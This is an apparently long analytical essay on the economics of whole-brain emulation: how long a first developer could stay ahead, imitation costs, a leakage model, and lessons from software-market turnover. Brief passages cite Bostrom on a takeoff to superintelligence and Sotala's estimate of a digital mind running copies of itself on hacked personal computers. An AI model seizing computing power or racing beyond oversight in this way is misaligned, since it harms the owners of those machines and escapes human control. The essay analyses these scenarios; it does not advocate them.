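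Miller concluded that people would expect cheap ems to remake society years before it happened, so he predicted government crash programmes worth trillions. These programmes would have state money and computers behind them, so a private pioneer would face much stronger rivals by the time ems were worth selling. Its own government might also take over its project, as Shulman predicted.

Miller's scenario depends on hardware being a good substitute for software. It can be, up to a point, because a developer who doesn't know which details of a cell matter could use extra computing to model all of them. But somebody must first measure those details. If nobody knows how a type of synapse changes as an animal learns, buying more processors won't reveal it, and even billionaires seeking prestige will have to wait for the measurements.

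### Where the field stands

The best evidence on the size of the first developer's lead comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. A laptop can comfortably run a model of a whole insect brain, so computing power isn't the obstacle to emulating the worm. Yet *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) reports that the digital worms built so far show only a few behaviours, often inaccurately. Those projects had little money, so neglect may explain some of the delay. Still, researchers have had a scan of the worm and enough computing power for years, and they lack a good account of how its cells behave.

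A wiring diagram leaves out much of what a cell model needs. Electron microscopes show a neuron's shape in fine detail but reveal very little about its receptors, ion channels and chemical messengers, which determine how strongly one cell affects another. According to Schons, nobody has produced a complete wiring diagram with these molecules marked on it. One promising method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve synapses while molecular labels stay in place.

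Recording living neurons would supply some of the missing information. Researchers have recorded about 80 percent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish brain at once and about half of those in the worm, mostly too slowly to detect single spikes. In humans the share is close to zero. Zanichelli and colleagues say that data combining wiring and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare. Inferring a cell's function from its structure alone remains an unsolved problem.

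Hanson is more optimistic about cell models. In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he pointed out that engineers have already made working replacements for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain. But engineers can measure the inputs and outputs of an ear far more easily than those of a cell deep in a brain.

Scanning has advanced further, though mostly in small animals. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a complete map of a female fruit fly's brain. The largest dense reconstruction in a mouse, from the MICrONS project, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. That block is roughly 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. A human sample about the same size as the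 MICrONS block contains about 16,000 identified cells, and researchers fully checked 104 of its neurons.

The $100 per neuron quoted earlier applies to animals with fewer than a million neurons. For mice, Schons puts the cost above $1,000 per neuron. At that price, a cubic millimetre like the MICrONS block would cost more than $120 million, a whole mouse brain about $70 billion, and a human brain $86 trillion. Images of a human brain would also fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) before compression.

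Most of this work is public. Zanichelli and colleagues used only publicly available data, and their project page offers 24 datasets and a cost calculator with formulas that anyone can inspect. Zebrafish researchers have released a benchmark for predicting neural activity. A developer starting now would therefore have much the same wiring diagrams and test data as its rivals.

The first developer's head start could change as the field grows. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in the past ten years, while Apple spent about 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period. Zanichelli and colleagues want specialised start-ups and focused research organisations to take on the larger engineering jobs. Start-ups would have more reason than university laboratories to keep their best data private, because they answer to investors.

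### Which technology looks likely to be last

Computing still needs to improve a great deal. One human-scale simulation used about 14,000 graphics processors and ran 120 times slower than real time. Assuming each processor rents for $3 an hour, an hour of human-speed thought would cost about $5 million, close to Miller's 2008 figure.

Slow connections between the processors caused much of that cost, and better engineering could remove some of it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron and its synapses need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, which would fit on roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of today's largest processors. If those processors could run the model in real time, an em-hour would cost between about $13,000 and $27,000. If prices halved every two years, that cost would fall to $50 in 16 to 18 years. Human neurons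 may need more memory than mouse neurons, but better software may reduce the total.

Scanning looks slower if its past trend continues. The fall in cost per neuron described earlier took about 40 years, so the cost halved roughly every five years. At that pace, cutting the cost of a human scan from $86 trillion to $10 billion would take about 70 years. The trend is probably too pessimistic, because recent AI methods have cut important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more. But the trend still makes Sandberg's assumption that scanning would take about a decade look optimistic.

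Cell models could take longer still, because they need recordings of a living brain as it works, whereas technicians can spend years imaging preserved tissue. Schons thinks robust recording of a whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, if ever. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and applying the rules to mammals. The Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that scientists could recreate a small animal's brain function within several years, and perhaps a human's in our lifetime. The institute's Anton Arkhipov also co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two sources aren't independent.

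On this evidence, computers will probably be ready before cell models and human scans are. The main exception is if ems need much finer detail than current estimates assume. The physicist Richard Jones argues that an emulation would have to model individual molecules, which he considers infeasible. In Sandberg's model, too, an em that needed roughly that level of detail would probably never arrive, because computers would not become powerful enough.

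If computers do come first, the first developer could start with many cheap ems. The computers would already be in use, so the developer would have to rent them or buy its own, but each em would need only a small part of the world's supply. That favours Shulman's side of the debate. It also weakens the reassurance in *Billion Dollar Bots*, because there might be no long period when ems existed but cost too much to matter.

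Rivals could still get a warning from animal emulations. Testing cell models in flies, fish and then mice is the obvious way to find out whether they work, so a convincing mouse emulation would probably come before a human one. Once somebody had demonstrated the mouse emulation, governments and large companies could see that much of the remaining work was scanning about 1,200 times as many neurons, a project so large that it would be hard to hide.

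Scanning could produce a long lead. Suppose that a human scan takes 4,000 microscope-years. A project with 2,000 microscopes would finish in two years, and a rival with 1,000 would need four. For two years, the leader could run its emulations on cheap computers while the rival had good cell models but no scan to emulate. The rival could shorten the wait by buying more microscopes, or avoid it by obtaining someone else's scan. If laboratories kept publishing their wiring diagrams, including the first complete human one, developers with good cell models could all start at the same time.

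## How fast rivals would catch up

Published wiring diagrams would give rivals a scan, but the leader could still keep secret its cell models and its methods for making ems cheaper. How long it stayed ahead would depend on how soon rivals found out what it had done and how long they took to do the same. Economists have measured both in ordinary industries.

### How soon rivals learn

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly information about their new technology leaked. Rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. An emulation project that lasted several years would therefore probably become known before it finished.

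Research that builds on another firm's work appears more slowly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the spread of ideas by citations and finds that the most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags presumably include the time the second firm spent on its own research, so its staff would have heard of the original idea earlier.

### What it costs to imitate

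A rival that knows how a product works still has to develop its own version. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes his 1981 study with Schwartz and Wagner of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They counted all the costs of legal imitation, from applied research to the start of marketing, including the cost of inventing around a patent. Imitators had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on estimates from the innovating firms.

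On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. But for about half the products, imitation took either less than 40 percent as long as the original or longer than the original. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that its patents didn't reveal.

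If the first affordable em took ten years to develop, an imitator starting from nothing would need seven years at the average ratio. Hanson's estimate of a one-year lead therefore makes sense only if rivals have already done most of the work when the leader succeeds. That is possible, since he expects dozens of projects, but he also expects most of them to fail within a decade.

Cheaper imitation weakens a natural monopoly but doesn't end it. If emulation software cost $10 billion to develop, an average imitator would spend $6.5 billion. Society would still pay for much of the same work twice, but the second developer would need fewer customers to break even. Mansfield reports limited evidence that industries are less concentrated when firms can copy one another cheaply.

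Patents gave the innovators in the 1981 study only modest protection. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent, but by about 30 percent in drugs and about 7 percent in electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper by forcing the innovator to disclose a secret. The same might be true for an em developer that sold em-hours from its own data centres.

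### What memory-chip makers learned from one another

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much chipmakers learn from their rivals' production experience. As much as 90 percent of a new chip's early output can be defective, and the share can fall below 10 percent as the maker gains experience. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of memory chips. They had no data on each firm's costs, so they inferred the costs from prices and market shares, assuming that the firms competed as in the Cournot model.

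Each time a chip maker's experience doubled, its costs fell by about 20 percent. A chip made by another firm added about 0.3 times as much to that experience as a chip the firm made itself. The rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so a typical firm gained more experience from its rivals' production than from its own. Knowledge spread between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country.

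A spillover of this size limits how far a leader can pull ahead. Suppose one firm has made 100 million chips and its only rival has made 1 million. Without spillovers, the rival's costs would be 4.4 times the leader's. With a spillover of 0.3, the leader's output would add the equivalent of 30 million chips to the rival's experience, and the rival's costs would be only 46 percent higher than the leader's. Even if the leader made a billion more chips, the gap would stay below about 47 percent.

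Little of this experience carried over from one generation of chips to the next. Irwin and Klenow found substantial carryover in only two of the seven cases. When the industry moved to 64K chips, seven new firms entered and five left. An em developer would probably keep more of its advantage, since a good model of a synapse should still be useful in the next version of its software.

The spillover estimate is less certain than the learning rate. It falls to about 0.2 if chip buyers respond less to price than Irwin and Klenow assumed, and rises to nearly 0.4 if they respond more. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also examines memory-chip makers, finds smaller learning effects after allowing for firms that make several products at once. Smaller learning effects would reduce the leader's cost advantage.

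### Races between the superpowers

Governments have more money than chip makers and stronger reasons to keep secrets. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives approximate lags between the United States and the Soviet Union for six technologies with military or symbolic importance.

| Technology | Leader and date | Lag of the other superpower |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months |
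| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months |

Bostrom notes that those who lagged behind often benefited from spying and published information. Seeing that something works can also encourage others to try it, as Hanson expected would happen with the first brain emulation. But secrecy can preserve a lead in a purely intellectual field. Cryptographers in British intelligence knew two central methods of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, and academics independently found them only in 1976 and 1978.

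Six cases are too few to establish a typical lag, but they show that determined, well-funded rivals can be anywhere from a month to five years apart. Whether such a lag is decisive depends on how much the leader can do in the meantime. Bostrom calls the passage from human-level to vastly superhuman machine intelligence a takeoff. If it takes days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

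When a takeoff lasts about a year, the outcome also depends on when the fastest progress comes. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to reach the point where the machine contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and another three months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the first point. Bostrom compares the projects to cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens when the first one reaches the top and speeds down the other side.

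The leading em developer could begin using ems as researchers while its rivals' ems still cost more than the engineers they could replace. Bostrom is asking whether a project could dominate the world, but a much smaller advantage could be enough to win most of a market.

### A model of leakage

The model in this section is a simple illustration and doesn't come from any published study. Let L be the leader's knowledge and F the follower's. The follower's own research makes its knowledge grow at rate g per year, and the leader's grows faster by d. The follower also learns a fraction f of the gap each year:

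dL/dt = (g + d)·L

dF/dt = g·F + f·(L − F)

If r is the follower's knowledge as a share of the leader's, these equations give

dr/dt = f − (f + d)·r

and r settles at f/(f + d), wherever it starts. The rates are continuous, so f = 1 means that a discovery takes about a year to leak on average, roughly as Mansfield found. If f were 0.2, it would take about five years, and if f were 12, about a month.

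| Leakage rate | d = 0 | d = 0.7 | d = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| f = 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| f = 12 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

At d = 0.7, a leader that leaked nothing would double its knowledge relative to the follower's about once a year. At d = 12, it would do so every three weeks. A one-year leak leaves the follower with 59 percent of the leader's knowledge in the slower case and 8 percent in the faster one. Leakage that keeps rivals close at today's pace of research would therefore not keep them close if only the leader's research sped up.

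If both developers' research speeds up equally, d is zero and any leakage eventually closes the relative gap. At f = 1, the gap halves about every eight months. So in the growth model described earlier, a leader with exponential growth keeps a constant percentage advantage over an equally equipped rival only if nothing leaks.

The gap's effect on the market depends on prices. In the invented em-hour market used earlier, suppose hardware is plentiful, the leader's ems cost $10 an hour, and costs are inversely proportional to knowledge. A follower with 59 percent of the leader's knowledge would have costs of $17 an hour and sell 44 percent of the hours. A follower with 8 percent would have costs of about $130, more than any customer would pay, so the leader would have the whole market.

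The leader's monopoly might not last long. Once a follower has its own affordable ems and as much hardware as the leader, its research grows as fast as the leader's. If it has 8 percent of the leader's knowledge at that point, then at f = 1 it has 66 percent a year later and 95 percent after three years. The gap may never close if the leader has more hardware, or if returns to research are so high that the leader's growth keeps accelerating.

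### When the follower is too far behind to learn

The model's assumption that some of each discovery leaks almost at once favors the follower. If every discovery instead stayed secret for exactly a year and the follower only copied, the follower would have half the leader's knowledge when that knowledge grows at a rate of 0.7 per year. At a rate of 12, the follower would have about one part in 160,000.

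A follower may also be unable to use what it learns. Bostrom adapts his cycling comparison here, noting that a rider gets shelter from the wind only when close behind another. The leader may have moved to a new technical platform, making its latest improvements useless to anyone still on the old one. In the leakage model, f then shrinks as the gap grows. If f is proportional to r, with a maximum of 1, the follower settles at r = 1 − d. At d = 0.7 it has 30 percent of the leader's knowledge rather than 59 percent, and once d reaches 1 it falls behind without limit.

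Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, finds a similar divide in a more detailed model of two economies competing over artificial general intelligence. The model tracks the gaps between them in technology, how widely they use it, and hardware. In some simulations the spread of technology closes an early gap, and in others feedback turns a small lead into extreme dominance. A leader can pull away even without self-improving technology, because wide use provides experience and profits that pay for more hardware. An em developer that sold early, as Hanson expects, could gain both the experience and the profits. The follower does best if it responds early, while the gap is small.

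Emulations could also help a developer extend its lead into other technologies. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, summarises his view that they would lengthen the front-runner's lead and might let it develop AI with little interference. An em team working twelve times as fast as people could do ten years of research in ten months, just inside Hanson's one-year lead. But the notes also report that emulation might produce a slower takeoff, which would make several competing powers more likely. The front-runner would avoid interference only if it finished the AI before its rivals had comparable ems.

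### What emulation would do to leakage

Some know-how leaks because engineers ask competitors for help. Von Hippel explains in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) that much of the know-how engineers use is too specialised to appear in publications. An engineer whose own firm lacks it must either work it out or ask someone who knows, often someone at a competitor making similar products.

An em developer could close this channel. Its emulated engineers couldn't take a job elsewhere or meet a rival's staff unless it let them, and it could run copies chosen for loyalty. This would push f well below the rate in Mansfield's survey, at least for discoveries ems made after the human engineers had left. But engineers at competing firms presumably help one another because each gets something in return. A developer that cut off its ems would lose that help, which would matter most if rivals were close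 behind or knew things it didn't.

Theft could have the opposite effect, because a thief could take the whole product at once. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that chip makers lose some site-specific knowledge when they move a process away from the place where engineers developed it. But emulation software would run just as well on a thief's computers, if they were the right kind. A stolen copy of an emulated engineer would also include her unwritten know-how, which is what made some products in the 1981 study hard to imitate.

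In the leakage model, such a theft would immediately raise r to nearly 1. It would also give the rival affordable researchers, so d would fall too, unless the leader had much more hardware. One theft could therefore help a rival more than years of ordinary leaks. Even if the stolen engineer refused to cooperate, the rival would have the software.

Some parts would be easier to steal than others. At the memory requirement estimated earlier, a saved em would take up between 1.3 and 2.6 million gigabytes. Copying that much over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 12 to 24 days, which would give the owner time to notice. The cell models and code might be far smaller, and a rival would need to steal only those if a complete human scan were already public.

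### Computer security and open development

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) links the danger from emulation to the contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can generally stop others from stealing time on their computers. Otherwise, its arrival is more likely to upset relations between states.

Stolen computing time could help a leader that had software but too little hardware. Sotala estimates that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hacked personal computers, assuming that each copy needs 10^13 operations per second and that personal computers have become a hundred times more powerful than in 2012. But the lowest figure Sotala cites for an upload is 10^18 operations per second, so the same machines would supply only about an eighth of the computing power needed to run one em at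 human speed. The slow connections between them would slow the em further. An em developer would have to break into data centres to gain much from theft.

Eckersley and Sandberg also ask whether researchers should develop emulation openly. They conclude that openness would make emulation safer if developers can secure the computers that run ems, but might make it more dangerous if computers are inherently insecure. They see some reason to expect that developers can secure them, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

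The recommendation that developers publish their cell models and code comes from a concern about catastrophe, but following it would also affect the number of firms. Rivals could use each improvement as soon as they had adapted it to their own systems. A leader might still have better hardware, better-trained emulations or a few unpublished tricks, but it couldn't have a monopoly on the software.

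Good computer security would make openness safer, but it would also make it easier for the developer to keep its knowledge secret. A firm that expects to earn trillions from exclusive control is unlikely to share what it knows, though governments and charities that fund the early research could require grant holders to publish their results. If security is poor, competitors may soon be running stolen copies of the software even if the developer tries to keep it secret.

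## Why leading software firms are usually displaced, and when they are not

A rival can compete with a program by writing a different one that does the same job. Leading spreadsheets, word processors and personal-finance programs have lost most of their market this way. If emulation software followed that pattern, the first developer could lose its lead even if it kept all its secrets.

Leading software firms can be displaced even though, by the cost test, one firm is usually the cheapest supplier, because a program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. Evans and Schmalensee (2002), in *Some Economic Aspects of Antitrust Analysis in Dynamically Competitive Industries*, argue that firms in high-technology markets compete for a whole market at a time, in a series of races that a rival with a much better product can win. They list firms that held very large market shares around 2000,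 including Microsoft, with 94 percent of PC operating systems, and Palm, with 83 percent of the American market for operating systems on handheld organisers. Palm's devices disappeared from the market about a decade later, but Windows still runs most of the world's desktop computers.

### Why a lead in software is easy to lose

Copyright covers a program's code but generally not the job it does, so rivals are free to write a substitute. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, appeared in 1979. By April 1982 a magazine could compare eighteen spreadsheets, according to *Major Markets*, a chapter by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. Lotus, which later led the market, sued several firms for imitating its program and won some of the cases. But in 1995 an appeals court ruled that copyright didn't protect its menu commands.

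Writing a substitute is also cheap compared with what the winner can earn. In 1988 Lotus had 70 percent of the spreadsheet market, which was worth $500 million according to the consultancy Korn Ferry. If each firm had to spend $20 million a year on development (an invented figure), the √(S/F) formula from the first section would predict five equal firms. The formula assumes that all firms sell the same thing, but spreadsheets differed in quality, and the maker of the best one could supply everybody. So low development costs gave the leader many challengers, but few of them lasted.

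Some challengers are volunteers who don't need to recover their costs, so a leader can't bankrupt them by cutting its price. A graduate student began the Linux operating system as a hobby, and volunteers developed it further. Evans and Schmalensee report that Linux had captured 24 percent of new server installations, and that Apache, another open-source program, had 60 percent of web servers.

Because buyers' needs differ, a newcomer can start by serving only some of them. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case*, describe how Quicken entered the market for personal-finance software. The leader, Managing Your Money, could track sophisticated investments. Quicken did little more than balance a chequebook and check a budget, but it did this well and cost less than a third as much. It overtook the leader within three years and added the advanced features later.

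A new platform can make a leader's existing product much less valuable. When PC users moved from DOS, which displayed text, to Windows, which displayed graphics, software firms had to write new versions of their programs. Customers had to learn something new anyway, so it was a good time to consider a rival.

Old programs also become harder to change, because each new feature has to work with everything already there. Newcomers don't have this constraint. Hanson thinks this is a general problem of complex systems that adapt to particular circumstances, including minds. He expects an em to become too inflexible to compete with younger ems after a few centuries of experience.

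### VisiCalc, Lotus 1-2-3 and Excel

VisiCalc listed for $250. According to DSS Resources, a site on the history of business software, Mitch Kapor offered an early version of his program to VisiCalc's publisher, which supposedly found it too limited. He co-founded Lotus instead and released 1-2-3 in January 1983 at $495. Reviewers judged it much better than VisiCalc, and by October it was selling more copies. Lotus took in $53 million in 1983 and $156 million in 1984, according to *A Brief History of Spreadsheets*. In 1985, Lotus bought VisiCalc and stopped selling it.

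Microsoft released Excel for the Apple Macintosh in 1985 and for the PC in late 1987. The PC version was slow and needed Windows, which few people used yet. In a 1988 magazine test, it came last by a wide margin in five of seven speed trials, though the reviewers thought no other spreadsheet had better features. Faster computers and a successful version of Windows in 1990 largely solved these problems. Excel then gained about eight percentage points of market share a year. Macmillan's *Competition Is “For the Market” Instead of “In the Market”*, a page from an economics textbook, puts Lotus's share at 70 percent in 1988 and Excel's at 70 percent in 1998.

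Lotus made several mistakes during those years. It neglected the Macintosh, where it could have learned to write graphical programs. It rewrote 1-2-3 in the programming language C so that it would run on other systems, then lost time making it fit in an ordinary PC's memory. It also bet on OS/2, IBM's rival to Windows. Its most original new spreadsheet, Improv, ran at first only on an expensive computer that few people bought.

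Even so, Lotus took about five years to lose its lead. Many businesses relied on macros, small programs written inside their spreadsheets, and converting these was expensive. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that customers also expected the next version of 1-2-3 to catch up, and stopped waiting only after two versions failed to.

They call this pattern "serial monopoly", in which one dominant firm follows another. One firm had most of the spreadsheet sales in 1984 and 1988, and a different firm did in 1998. The amount a software firm typically received for a spreadsheet also fell by over 80 percent between 1988 and 1997, to about $50.

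Liebowitz and Margolis credit Excel's success to its quality. According to the publisher's summary of their book, *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (Independent Institute), Excel won 28 comparative reviews and Lotus won one. But Microsoft also owned Windows, which could have helped Excel regardless of its quality. Their best answer is that Microsoft also owned Windows when it launched a cheaper rival to Quicken, yet it failed to take Quicken's customers. Schmalensee makes a similar argument about turnover in software, but he had testified for Microsoft in its antitrust trial.

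Serial monopoly can also end. Excel has been the standard business spreadsheet for more than thirty years. Evans and Schmalensee allow for this, noting that American car making was full of disruptive innovation in 1910 and had settled down by 1950.

### How pioneers fare in other markets

Until the 1990s, most research on market pioneers found that they did very well. Much of it used a business database called PIMS, in which pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent and almost half led their markets.

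In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) identified two serious faults in this evidence. The database included only firms that had survived, and it relied on their descriptions of themselves. A firm counted as a pioneer if an employee called it "one of the pioneers", and 52 percent of firms qualified. To find the first firm to sell each product, Golder and Tellis used articles and books written when the market was new. They also recorded the "early leader", the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

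| | PIMS pioneers | First firms to sell | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading | almost half | 11% | 53% |
| Failed | left out | 47% | 8% |

The last two columns cover 36 product categories, from chewing gum to video recorders. The researchers chose some of these categories for their famous pioneers or long-lived leaders, which should have biased the results in favour of pioneers. Even so, in the categories that began after the Second World War, the first firm typically led for only five years.

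Golder and Tellis measured market share, not profit, so a pioneer that failed may still have made money. Most of their categories were consumer goods, whereas a developer of emulations would sell mainly to employers. Their figures are better as evidence against an automatic advantage for pioneers than as a forecast for any one industry.

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes how a pioneer could gain a lasting advantage by keeping a technical lead through experience or patents, buying up scarce resources before others need them, or winning customers who later find it costly to switch. The paper weighs these advantages against the savings that followers make by copying, changes in technology or in what customers want, and established firms' reluctance to change. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) mentions freeze-dried coffee, where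 Taster's Choice overtook the pioneer, Maxim, by finding a better way to present the product.

For emulation, much depends on which firm counts as the pioneer. A laboratory that ran one slow em at enormous cost would be what Golder and Tellis call a "product pioneer", the first to make a working model. Shulman is interested in the first project whose ems cost less than skilled workers. That project might also be the first to spend heavily on a large market, which is how Golder and Tellis explain the success of early leaders. Early leaders in post-war markets entered five years after the first seller on average, so followers had far longer to catch up than the year Hanson allows.

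### What keeps a leader in place

A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how this can give one product the whole market. Suppose half of buyers value product A $10 more than product B, the other half value B $10 more than A, and each existing user makes a product worth 10 cents more to the next buyer. Once A leads by more than 100 users, even people who prefer B will buy A. Buyers arrive in random order, so the gap between the products rises and falls by chance until one leads by more than 100 users. Everyone then buys that product, which may have won by luck.

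This requires every extra user to add value. If the benefit levels off at $5, say, buyers who prefer B by $10 will never give it up, and both products survive.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that network effects mattered much for spreadsheets. They argue that if network effects had mattered, Excel would have gained customers slowly at first and then much faster once it passed some critical size, but its share rose at a fairly steady rate. *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, a statistical study of spreadsheet prices from 1987 to 1992, found that a program with 1 percent more existing users sold for 0.75 percent more. Programs that used Lotus's style of menus sold for 46 percent more on average. These results are compatible with Excel's steady rise, because buyers seem to have valued a large network, but a rival could join Lotus's network by imitating its menus and reading its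 files.

Leading firms have reason to resist making their products compatible with rivals' products. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro found in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

Switching costs can protect a leader even without network effects. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer reviewed the research in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). Firms often offer new customers a low price, then raise it once leaving has become difficult. A small rival may do well by serving people who haven't yet chosen a supplier, but luring away the leader's existing customers will be expensive.

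A leader can also keep its place by learning faster. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan model two firms whose costs fall with every sale. Both cut prices to gain experience, and the leader often cuts further because it gains more from extending its lead than the follower gains from catching up.

The invented em-hour market used earlier shows when this happens. Suppose hardware is plentiful, the leader's ems cost $10 an hour and the follower's cost $20. Both want a contract that would teach the winner how to cut its costs. Winning would cut the follower's cost by $10, to $10, and the leader's by $5, to $5, because the leader has less left to learn. The contract is worth $444 to the leader and $431 to the follower, so the leader bids more and pulls further ahead. If the leader could cut its cost only to $6, the contract would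 be worth $396 to the leader and $416 to the follower, so the follower would win it and match the leader's cost.

### Windows and Google Search

People want the operating system that runs the most programs, and programmers write for the one with the most users. In the antitrust case against Microsoft, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson called this an "applications barrier to entry". The US government and 20 states sued in May 1998, and the trial court found in April 2000 that Microsoft had broken the law (Schmalensee 2002, *Lessons from the Microsoft Case*). An appeals court agreed in 2001 that the company had illegally protected its monopoly, but overturned Jackson's order to split it in two.

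Liebowitz and Margolis object that OS/2 had many programs and lost to Windows anyway. That suggests having many programs isn't enough to win, but it doesn't show that a newcomer with hardly any could have displaced Windows, and on desktop computers none has. Microsoft lost ground only when people began doing on phones much of what they had done on PCs, because phones needed new programs and Windows had no advantage there.

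Big firms have become more alert to such changes. Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Windows, told The Wall Street Journal (2019) that even the largest companies now invest heavily in any potential new platform, especially one that could displace them.

Google's lead in search has lasted almost as long. Macmillan's *Examples of Network Goods Facing Virtuous and Vicious Cycles* lists AltaVista as the leading search engine from 1997 to 2000 and Google from 2001 onward. People gain nothing directly from others using the same search engine, and they can try another in seconds. But Google learns from every search which results people click on, which helps it improve later results.

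In August 2024 federal district judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled about 90 percent of American searches and paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Mehta found that Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing did in over 17 years.

In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He didn't ban payments for default placement or make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he gave weight to the new competition from AI chatbots. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February.

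Google won its market with a better product, but the court found that it had used unlawful contracts to keep that market. Its long dominance is therefore poor evidence that data alone can protect a leading firm.

### How hard it would be to leave an em supplier

Employers that switched spreadsheets had to retrain their staff, but switching em suppliers might require little retraining because managers already know how to work with people. A new em accountant would speak the same language as the old one and use the same accounting programs.

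The new accountant wouldn't know the firm, though. An em might spend a year learning a company's customers and habits. If she runs only on the first supplier's software, the company would lose her experience by switching suppliers, much as it could lose its macros by switching spreadsheet programs.

Copying makes this loss smaller than it seems. Suppose a firm rents 10,000 copies of one accountant, each working 8,000 hours a year, and a rival charges 10 cents an hour less. Switching would save $8 million a year. If the replacement needs 2,000 hours of training at $1 an hour, the firm can train one em for $2,000 and copy her. Running her a hundred times faster would cut the training to less than a day, apart from any time she had to spend with human colleagues. A firm that employed thousands of ems who each knew something different would lose much more by switching.

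A rival might try to translate a saved em into its own format, much as some spreadsheet makers wrote programs to read Lotus macros. This could be harder with ems, because two developers may leave out different biological details to make their ems cheaper. The leader's file might then lack something the rival's model needed. The original scan would contain the missing detail, but not what the em had learned since.

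The leader could make switching harder by keeping all saved ems in its own data centres. Katz and Shapiro's work suggests that it would also resist a common file format. Employers could protect themselves by demanding the right to take their ems' files with them, and they would have the most bargaining power before they signed up. Ownership of the scans would also matter, because scanning destroys the brain. A supplier with the only scan of a brilliant engineer could keep customers who wanted her even if its software was mediocre.

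### Network effects and learning in an em market

Direct network effects look weak. Ems from different suppliers could talk and exchange documents, so an employer would have little reason to care which supplier its business partners used. One possible exception is surface mind reading, which Hanson suggests ems could do by putting matching brain areas into matching states. Teams that relied on this would presumably need compatible software.

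An indirect effect similar to the one that protected Windows is more plausible, with trained ems in the role of programs. Investors would prefer to train ems on the software that most employers used, and employers would prefer the software with the best choice of trained ems. A newcomer with cheaper software but few trained ems could struggle to find customers. It could overcome this if ems were easy to translate to its software, or if it paid for the first few hundred to be trained. Hanson's estimate that the 1,000 most productive clans would earn most wages suggests that a newcomer wouldn't need a huge number of ems.

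The leader would also learn from its customers. If it hosted millions of ems, it would discover which shortcuts caused errors or distress, much as Google learns from clicks. But while Bing needs users to get comparable data, a rival em developer could get much of it without customers by running ems of its own. It would have to pay for the computers, and it might miss problems that appear only in real jobs.

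### Which causes of turnover would apply to emulation

Rivals could write a substitute for the leader's emulation software without seeing its code, since they would all be copying the human brain. But they would also need measurements of how brain cells behave, which programmers can't produce without a laboratory. A student is unlikely to build emulation software as a hobby, the way one started Linux, unless laboratories have already published the measurements and a working model.

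Differences in what buyers want would keep fewer suppliers in business than they do in ordinary software. An employer who needs a cheerful nurse and a patient auditor could rent ems of two different people, and the same program could run both. The market might still support a cheap, simplified product for routine work and a more faithful one for difficult work. A rival could start with the cheap version and improve it, as Quicken did.

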